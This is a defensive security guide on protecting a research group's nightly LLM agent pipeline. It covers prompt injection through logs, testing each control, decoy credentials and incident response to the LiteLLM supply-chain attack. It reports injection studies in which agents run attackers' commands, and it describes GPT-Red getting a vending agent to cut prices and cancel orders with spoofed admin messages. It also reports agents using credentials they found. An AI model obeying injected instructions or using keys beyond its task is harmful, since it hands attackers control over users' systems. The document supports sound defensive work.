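Deleting a transcript may achieve little once it is public. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* found that after developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, the credentials survived in more than 50 copies made by other people.

*RealClawBench* (2026), a set of test tasks built from employees' agent sessions, kept the raw logs private and published cleaned versions. It then audited every instruction and file in all 281 packages and found no remaining credentials. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) deleted the sessions its participants had uploaded, without publishing any.

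Before publishing the nightly job's traces, a group should run its secret scanner on the exact files it will release, because a later processing step can put back a secret that an earlier step removed. Someone should also read at least a sample, because scanners miss passwords written in ordinary sentences. If either check finds a working key, the group should replace the key as well as delete it from the transcript, because the transcript was already in the bucket and at the model provider.

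### When an agent reads the logs

If the nightly job fails, a student may ask an agent to read the log and fix the problem. Part of that log is text that strangers wrote. Error messages often quote the input that caused them, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers choose the web addresses, browser names and usernames that servers record. The fetching step doesn't save HTTP headers, where many web injections appear, but the agent would still read those headers if a debugging log recorded them.

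In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands, many disguised as official repair instructions, in realistic cloud logs and error reports. The eight models tested could investigate and run commands, which the test intercepted. The table shows five of these models. The first two result columns show how often a model's first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word. The last column shows how often the model tried a dangerous command after reading a harmless log.

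| Model | Attacker's command, model may fix problems | Attacker's command, model told only to report | Dangerous command after a harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model not to fix anything helped a lot, but not enough for Llama. A model could notice the attack and still act unsafely. Gemini once removed a suspicious address from a planted command and tried to run the rest. Sonnet never used the attacker's exact command, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 19% of the attacks.

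Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log entries. The models date from April 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may resist better, but the test used only fixed attacks, and attacks that adapt to the model may succeed more often.

Shah recommends giving such an agent read-only tools and requiring a person's approval for any change. For the nightly job, the agent can read a copy of the log in a container whose only credential is a pass for the model proxy. It writes a diagnosis, and the student decides which commands to run.

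## Testing whether the controls work

Cline deleted the wrong npm token in February 2026, and trying the old one once would have revealed the mistake. The nightly job's controls can also fail without anyone noticing, because the job delivers a normal report whether or not its firewall is on.

One control can also hide the failure of another. If the model ignores a planted instruction to contact an outside server, the firewall hasn't been tested. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack on another layer. The group should therefore test each control separately, using a script that always tries to connect to an outside server to test the firewall.

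### A test for each control

Credentials are the quickest to check. An attempt to overwrite last week's summary using the launcher's storage credential should fail, and so should a login with a retired key.

To test the secret scanner, a group member creates a GitHub token with no permissions, puts it in a script and tries to push the script to a test branch. The test passes if GitHub blocks the push and identifies the token. If the scanner fails, the push succeeds and no alert arrives. A real token works better than an invented string, which may lack a valid checksum, or a sample key from a provider's documentation, which many scanners ignore. The member repeats the test with the token in a notebook's saved output, then revokes it.

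The cooldown test needs a package that is too new to install but harmless if the control fails. The group can publish its own tiny package on PyPI, with one version from last month and another from a few minutes ago. An ordinary install command should choose the older version. The group should test every route packages arrive by, including the script that updates the lock file and the one that handles the agent's requests. McMahon's laptop got the poisoned LiteLLM through an editor's tool server, a route that a test of the project's own install command would have missed.

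To test document cleaning, the group adds papers containing a harmless instruction, such as to write "heliotrope" in the field for the study's method. One paper has it in white text and another in a visible sentence. The cleaning step should remove the white text or set the file aside every time. The summariser may well follow the visible instruction, but the check on fixed fields should reject "heliotrope" because it isn't on the list of methods. The control has failed if the word reaches the analysis agent's input.

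The group should also put a third copy of the instruction in a saved summary, to test whether an injection from one night can affect a later night. Chu found no benchmark that covers these attacks, so the group has to write its own test.

The firewall test is a script in the agent's container that tries to contact a server the group runs elsewhere, first by name and then by numerical address. It also tries GitHub, PyPI and the cloud metadata address, and looks up a made-up name in a domain whose name server the group controls. All of these attempts should fail. The script also calls the model proxy, which should succeed, because a container with a broken network would pass every other part of the test. The group should also check the logs of its outside server and name server, since a lookup can leave the machine even when the container reports an error.

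To test the logs, the group gives a run a distinctive name and puts a fake key in a request header, an environment variable and a tool's output. A script then searches the workflow log, the proxy's log, the traces and any error dumps. It should find the run's name in each and the key in none. If the name is missing, the script probably searched the wrong place. The key may also appear in altered form. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which tests ways to detect agents leaking planted secrets, includes keys that are encoded in Base64, reversed, or split into fragments across several turns. The script should look for at least fragments and Base64, which some ordinary login headers use.

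### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a canary token or honeytoken, is a key that opens nothing and that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A monitoring service sends an alert when someone tries it. To test one, a group member copies it out of the pipeline and uses it from another computer. The test passes if a person sees an alert within 15 minutes that identifies where the key was copied from. Each location needs a different decoy so that the alert can identify it.

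In April 2025, decoy AWS keys exposed a theft at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company had placed the decoys among its GitHub secrets. The company's *Grafana security update* (2025) traces the theft to a `pull_request_target` workflow that ran an outsider's code. According to its *Canary tokens* (2025), the attacker ran TruffleHog to find out which stolen keys worked, and TruffleHog's call to AWS set off the alarm. Staff contained the intrusion within minutes. TruffleHog recognises some free decoys without contacting AWS, so a group should also test its decoys against the scanners that thieves use.

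The same company fared worse in May 2026, after the TanStack attack. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an attacker with a working credential began copying its repositories on 14 May, and the security team learned of this about 43 hours later from a ransom demand. The review doesn't mention decoys, but an attacker who already has a working credential has little need to try others.

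Tracebit's *Detecting CI/CD Supply Chain Attacks with Canary Credentials* describes a more controlled test. Tracebit, which sells decoys, changed the malicious Trivy code to print what it stole and try the stolen AWS keys, then ran it in a workflow that contained decoy keys. The resulting alert identified the repository, job and run. Tracebit points out that the original malware could also send stolen data through GitHub, which most firewalls permit. A decoy key can reveal such a theft, but only once someone uses it.

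The firewall should block any call to AWS from the agent's container, so an alarm from the decoy AWS key stored there would mean that the key had already left the container, perhaps in the report.

#### Whether AI attackers take the bait

Several 2026 studies tested decoys on AI agents acting as attackers. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of the decoy from that of ordinary repairs. A small model with 4 billion parameters attacked a mock database whose debugging page leaked a working key, in 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

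| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent stole data | Sessions in which the decoy exposed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | No decoy |
| Removed | 0 | No decoy |
| Returns a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, and the decoy added only detection. The decoy's position probably matters, since in an earlier exploratory run a larger model ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the server and went straight to the real key.

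In another run, an agent with a legitimate task had the correct key in its prompt but used the decoy it found instead, and the system cut it off. The nightly job's own agent could do the same. That would be a false alarm about an intruder, but the group would still want to know that its agent uses keys it finds. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the study.

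Larger studies by companies also found that agents often take bait. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models the kind of information an attacker collects about a target and asked what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time, while 47 human testers chose it 37% of the time, according to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). Even when models identified something as a trap in their reasoning, they still chose to attack it 73% of the time. But the models were only answering a questionnaire, so getting caught had no consequences.

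Tracebit let ten models attack a test cloud environment in 951 runs and reports that decoys gave warning before the first critical action in 95.9% of runs. In a later post, Tracebit applies that percentage only to agents that gained administrator access. Telling agents that decoys might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%.

Attackers can prepare for decoys as well. *Rouxii* (2026) compared agents that differed only in their prompts, and those briefed on deception recognised decoy systems 97% of the time, against 19% for the rest. Tracebit added nine further tricks, such as a fake report that labels real targets as decoys, which reduced the runs in which an agent reached any objective from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. Astra still succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs, and Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Decoys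 are cheap enough to be worth having, but a decoy that nobody has triggered is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

### What a clean result proves

Most of these tests should give the same result every time, so a single failure means something is broken. Whether the model obeys an injected instruction is partly a matter of chance, so testing for it requires many trials.

Suppose each hostile document succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n documents succeeds is:

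1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 500 hostile documents and p = 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. At p = 0.1% it is still 39%. The nightly job would take about 340 years to collect 500 injections from random web pages at the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured. The calculation matters if someone publishes many hostile pages on the group's subject.

Suppose the group runs n trials and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

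| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that 500 hostile documents at that rate include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The first row is a real case from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be 2.3%.

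#### When trials are not independent

Running one document 300 times tests only one wording, not 300 different attacks. Repeated attempts on one scenario also aren't independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 showed. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100, so the formula that assumes independence overstates the risk here. But one change to the prompt or model can make attacks in many documents succeed on the same night.

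A fixed test underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each attempt, because p rises. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every failure. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 72%, compared with 1% if p had stayed the same. Real attackers won't improve this regularly, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect. With equal numbers of queries, a model that could revise its attack after seeing the target's response succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

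The nightly job provides this kind of feedback. Its reports are public, so someone who plants a page can check the next morning whether it worked. The code is also public, so an attacker can practise on a copy without having to guess the prompt.

### Attacks by trained models

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, learns by playing against the models it attacks. Each round of training works as follows:

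1. The software selects an ordinary agent task, a harmful goal, and one place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target model, reads what happened and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something an outsider couldn't control.
4. The final attack goes into a new run. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the harmful goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
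5. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Its attack used false metadata to make a message look like it came from an administrator.

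GPT-Red's adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 in almost 4% of attempts, but the model resisted every attack that people had written for the same scenarios in 2025. GPT-5.6 scored from just over 50% to 89% on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, many of which were chosen for difficulty. Grading errors may explain some of those shortfalls.

An attacker can improve without special training. *AutoPI* (2026) started with a benchmark's standard injections, which worked in 10.4% of scenarios against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, and eventually succeeded in 68.2% by revising them. Another attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 42.6% on its first attempt. The group should therefore record the attacker type and number of attempts with any success rate.

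A research group can run a modest version itself. It gives a capable model a test copy of the pipeline, without real data or keys, and 50 attempts to get the word "heliotrope" into the report. The copy should use the same model and prompt as the real job because, as Wallace and colleagues found, attacks that work on one model often fail on another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also cites a competition that found significant barriers to transferring attacks between open and frontier models. The group should therefore search for new attacks whenever it changes models.

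A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was incompetent. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, agents tried 90 times to export data, each time to an address that didn't exist. The group should first confirm that its attacker succeeds against a copy of the pipeline with the controls turned off.

### What the controls cost

To check that the pipeline still works with a new control, the group can run it with and without the control on 50 harmless papers whose results a person has already extracted, then count correct fields and unfinished steps. Controls can greatly reduce the number of tasks completed. On the AgentDyn benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that agents using two defences, DRIFT and PFI, completed 18.3% and 15.0% of ordinary tasks, less than half the undefended agent's rate.

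False alarms are easier to judge as a weekly count than as a percentage. The PromptGuard classifier's ten or so false alarms a night would come to about 70 a week. At five minutes each, they would take almost six hours to review, and people will soon start dismissing alerts unread. Decoys should cause far fewer false alarms, though some Grafana staff triggered decoys by looking around before the company announced them. Grafana Labs also advises caution with decoys in public repositories, where automated scanners find and try them.

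The third drawback is the delay to an urgent fix. In a drill, the group pretends that the newest version of its test package fixes a serious flaw, then measures the time from when someone posts a mock advisory to when the pipeline runs that exact version. A day is a sensible limit, given the 36 hours that LiteLLM users had in April. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free package proxy by Andrew Nesbitt that applies a cooldown to more than 20 registries and allows exceptions for single packages. After the drill, the group should repeat the cooldown test, in case someone left the exception in place.

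### Acceptance tests for the nightly job

The firewall test takes seconds, so the launcher can run it every night before starting the agent and stop if the test fails. The other intervals are starting points for a small group. Any change to a control should also trigger its test.

| Control | Test and pass criterion | How often | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential scope | Overwriting an old summary and using a retired key both fail | Monthly | Refusals in the service logs |
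| Secret scanner | GitHub blocks a token with no permissions in a script and in a notebook | Monthly | Error message and alert |
| Decoy credentials | Using each decoy elsewhere alerts a person within 15 minutes | Every three months | Times of use and alert, name of the recipient |
| Cooldown | Every install route chooses the older test version | Monthly | Installer logs |
| Cleaning and fixed fields | "Heliotrope" never reaches the agent, from a paper or a saved summary | Weekly | Test files, model version, traces |
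| Model's resistance | No success in 300 different injections, then 50 attempts by an adaptive attacker | At each change of model or prompt | Attacks, number of attempts, successes, upper bound |
| Egress control | Every forbidden request fails and the model proxy answers | Every night | Container output, outside server and name server logs |
| Log redaction | A search finds the run's name in every log and the fake key in none | Weekly | Search script, its results, list of places searched |
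| Usefulness | The job handles 50 harmless papers as well as before | At each new control | Extracted fields, unfinished steps |
| False alarms | Someone can read every alert in an hour a week | Weekly count | Alerts and the decision on each |
| Urgent fixes | The pipeline runs the fixed version within a day | Twice a year | Times of the mock advisory and installation |

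## Responding to a leaked credential

A scanner's alert or a triggered decoy only helps if someone disables the leaked credential. In May 2026 LiteLLM's staff noticed that they had published a key. They marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and in October an attacker used it to take over the company's release process.

### The order of work

Suppose a student commits a notebook to the nightly job's public repository, and the saved output contains the group's model API key. The group should take these steps in order:

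1. Revoke the key. Whoever sees the alert disables the key at the service that issued it, then tries it to confirm that the service refuses it. Waiting for evidence of misuse gives a thief more time. If a sudden stop would do real harm, the group can issue the replacement first and revoke the old key minutes later, but the nightly job can easily miss a night.
2. Replace it. Someone creates the new key on a computer that the attacker can't have touched, with no more scope than the job needs. If malware stole the old key, the infected machine must not receive the new one until step 5 is complete.
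3. Find what the key could reach. This includes any other secrets that a thief could have read with it. Each of those needs the same treatment, starting from step 1.
4. Check how anyone used it. The search should start from the moment the key became readable, which may be months before the alert. The group should save copies of the logs first, before they expire.
5. Rebuild affected machines. If an attacker could run code on a machine, the group reinstalls it from a clean image. Committing a key by mistake doesn't infect the student's laptop, so many leaks don't need this step.
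6. Clean the repository's history. This comes last because a revoked key is harmless. Rewriting history also changes the hash of every later commit, which disrupts everyone else's copy, and it can destroy evidence of when the key leaked.

Revoking the key may not shut the attacker out. If it is a cloud key, the attacker may already have exchanged it for a temporary credential that works until it expires, or used it to read a different key. The group therefore has to work out what the key could access before it can know which services' logs to search.

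### Why overwriting a commit does not undo a leak

If the student deletes the key in a new commit, the old commit stays in the repository's history. A force-push replaces the branch's history with one that never contained the key, but GitHub usually keeps the old commit and displays it to anyone who has its hash. The hash may still appear in a link, a pull request or GitHub's public record of pushes.

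LiteLLM soon overwrote its leak with a force-push. Five months later, the company's account of the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), could still link to the file in the overwritten commit.

GitHub can remove an abandoned commit on request, but it can't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. Attackers can monitor public commits for keys, as GitGuardian does, and copy a key before its owner overwrites it.

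### Why leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. Owners probably revoke a leaked secret within the first few days or never. If they had revoked these secrets at a steady rate, only about one in eight would have stopped working each year. The sample covers only secrets GitGuardian could test, so the share for all leaked secrets may differ.

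When a key leaks, nobody may know whose it is. The person who created it may have left, and a random string doesn't show which programs use it. A short register prevents this by listing each key's owner, the jobs that use it and the page for disabling it.

Even when a leaked key has a known owner, that person may hesitate to revoke it, because doing so can break a service that nobody remembered was using it. Rotating keys regularly reduces this fear, since the group finds forgotten uses at a time it chooses. Giving each job its own key also helps, because revoking one then stops only that job.

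Scanners can't check whether some credentials, such as passwords for internal databases, still work, so the owner has to test them by hand.

None of these reasons seems to explain LiteLLM's failure, because its staff knew which key it was and that it had to be revoked. They apparently had no check that anyone had revoked it. A group should close a revocation task only after someone has tried the old key and recorded that it was rejected. The monthly test of retired keys would also have caught the omission by the end of June, provided the key was on the list.

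### How one key led to a malicious release

The file that LiteLLM committed on 27 May contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to GitHub repositories. The platform needed a GitHub token to do this, and Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM had given it a personal token belonging to the organisation's owner, with unlimited scope.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copy the owner's token, which allowed them to control every repository in the organisation. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before making sensitive changes, but not when they make the change with this kind of token.

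That evening the attacker added workflows to throwaway branches in two repositories. The workflows sent the secrets they could access to an outside address, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026). Evidence of the workflows survived, and Zanki (2026) reported it in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* on the day the company published its account.

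The workflows gave the attacker the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the company's code, as well as tokens for other internal systems. The attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to AI models.

On 21 October the attacker targeted the repository that builds LiteLLM's releases, aiming to make it fetch the source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copy whose account name differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen. The attacker first proposed the change in the ordinary way but couldn't get it approved. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions and push the change directly.

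One engineer's token was then used to start the release, and the other's to approve it. Normally the approval has to come from a special account that works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release.

The table combines the times from Jensen and Wang, The Hacker News, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users.

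| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event | Minutes after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI | 0 |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images | 7 |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs | 14 |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack | 27 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it | About 80 |
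| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release | 104 |
| 13:51 | The images are gone from GitHub's container registry | 132 |
| 14:20 | The images are gone from Docker Hub | 161 |

An outsider found the malware in less than half an hour, but LiteLLM took almost another hour to notice the report. It was not yet 6 a.m. in California, and the company had to wake the people who could remove the images from Docker Hub. A research group has the same problem at night, so it should let whoever is awake disable any key without asking permission, and keep the instructions where that person can find them.

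Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use, according to an analysis by the security company Wiz (reported in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, though these include automatic copies that never ran. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

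### The controls that could have stopped it

| Link in the attack | Control | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The master key still worked in October | Revocation | Absent: staff marked the key for revocation but didn't revoke it |
| The agent platform held an owner's token | Scope | Absent: the token gave access to every repository |
| The attacker changed the release repository | Branch protection | Blocked the first attempt, then bypassed with the owner's token |
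| Two stolen tokens started and approved the release | Release approval | Relaxed earlier that week |
| Users received a signed release | Signing | Worked as designed, on the attacker's files |

Revoking credentials and limiting their scope mattered most. Without the master key, the attacker would have needed another way into the platform. If the token could only propose changes to selected repositories, somebody would have had to approve the attacker's proposals, and LiteLLM's reviewers did not approve the critical one.

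The other controls depended on the owner's account. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have relaxed the approval rule with the owner's token even if the company hadn't. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to keep the audit log looking normal. The office device would therefore have forced the attacker to change another setting, which someone might have noticed, but it would not have made the attack impossible.

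The nightly job has a smaller version of this weakness. Changes to the main branch require review, but anyone who steals a token that can turn off this rule can bypass it. Automated jobs should therefore never use a token from the repository's administrator account.

### What the signature proved

LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack, in which the attacker uploaded files directly with a stolen PyPI token. Dholakia and Jaff said at the time that they wanted users to be able to verify releases even if someone stole the company's registry credentials. Someone who stole only those credentials would not have the signing key, so users who check signatures would notice a problem with the release.

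LiteLLM signs images with a tool called cosign. Its pipeline calculates the image's hash and signs it with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the image hasn't changed since someone with access to the private key signed it. It doesn't prove that the source code came from LiteLLM's repository or that anybody reviewed it.

In October the attacker did not need to steal the signing key because, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A user who checked the image's signature would have seen a valid result. The published command for checking the signature downloads the public key from LiteLLM's GitHub repository, so an attacker with the owner's token could probably have replaced that key too.

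A provenance attestation would probably have looked normal too, because it records which repository's workflow published the package, and the attacker had changed only where that workflow fetched its code.

Comparing the package with its source code would have revealed more. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the source archive on PyPI didn't match the commit tagged v1.107.0, but matched a later commit except for five edited files. An extra line in one of these, a build settings file, added a folder of malware to the installed package.

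However, the other four edits were harmless and also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases, so an automatic comparison that rejected every difference would have rejected those releases too. Someone would have had to read the differences and notice the one line that didn't belong.

### How the explanation changed, and what LiteLLM did afterwards

Park records that on the evening of the attack, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Two days later, Jensen and Wang traced the theft to the master key. The company left its earlier posts online, with a note that parts of them were wrong or incomplete.

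Early explanations are often wrong because investigators have seen only some of the logs. A team that acted only on LiteLLM's first explanation would have closed the exposed server and replaced the developer's token, but left the master key working. The attacker could then have used that key to read the new token if it reached the platform. LiteLLM avoided this by assuming that the attacker had every credential the company owned. It locked its public registries and removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those the investigation had not linked to the attack.

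The company also replaced its signing key on 23 October. A week later it added the new key's fingerprint, a short string that identifies it, to its incident post so that users could check they had the right key. Since 15 November its releases have used keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the genuine pipeline would still have signed the attacker's files.

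LiteLLM is also fixing flaws in its own code after a review by the security company Trail of Bits, and is releasing the fixes over several weeks. Fixes for the most severe flaws go first to a private registry for enterprise customers. LiteLLM's reason is that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack on users who haven't upgraded. A research group that installs LiteLLM from PyPI therefore gets those fixes later, and anyone who obtains the private version in the meantime could compare it with the public one and work out the flaw.

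### After installing a malicious package

A group may have received version 1.107.0 on 21 October if it ran an unpinned `pip install` between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC, or if it started an official container image tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` or `main-stable` between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC. The official image was safe in March, so practices that protected a group then may not have protected it in October.

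Uninstalling the package isn't enough, because running `pip uninstall` starts the malware again. The release placed three files in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python loads two of them whenever it starts, as it did with the startup file in March, and pip is itself a Python program. Park therefore advises deleting the malicious files before using pip to reinstall a clean version.

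Deleting the files doesn't undo what the malware has already done. On Linux and macOS, it also started a background program. Singh explains that every hour, this program looks up a server's address in a file on GitHub, runs the credential theft again, and downloads and runs new code from the server. That code could have installed more malware anywhere on the machine. A new key on the machine could be stolen within the hour, so the machine has to be rebuilt before it receives any replacement keys.

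The group should assume that the attacker has everything the malware could read:

- environment variables of every process it could inspect, not only Python programs
- SSH keys, cloud credentials, and settings or key files with names such as `.env` and `.pem`
- temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service
- logins for AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor
- saved browser passwords, and cookies that keep someone logged in
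- on a LiteLLM gateway, the provider keys in its database

A recording of the network traffic can show that data left the machine, but not which data, because the malware encrypted it before sending it to a lookalike address, `litellm.dev`. The group therefore can't shorten the list by studying the traffic. The response follows the same order as for a single leaked key, with a few additions:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop its scheduled jobs.
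2. On a different, clean computer, revoke every credential on the list. Start with those that can create other credentials or publish code. Changing a password may leave a stolen cookie valid, so log out of all sessions as well.
3. Create the replacements, but keep them off the infected machine.
4. Search the service logs from the time of installation. Look for new keys, new accounts, unfamiliar workflows and unexpected model use on cloud accounts.
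5. Copy the disk if anyone will want to examine it, then rebuild the machine from an image made before the attack, with a lock file that names a clean version such as 1.106.2.
6. Delete copies of the malicious version from package caches, internal mirrors and any container images built that day. Otherwise the rebuilt machine may install it again.

The work needed to respond to a leaked credential depends on what the machine held. In the split version of the nightly job, the group could disable the credential issued for that night, delete the agent's container and discard the night's output. In the original version, the group would have to revoke all three permanent secrets, inspect every repository the student's token could change, and compare years of saved summaries with a backup, if it had one.
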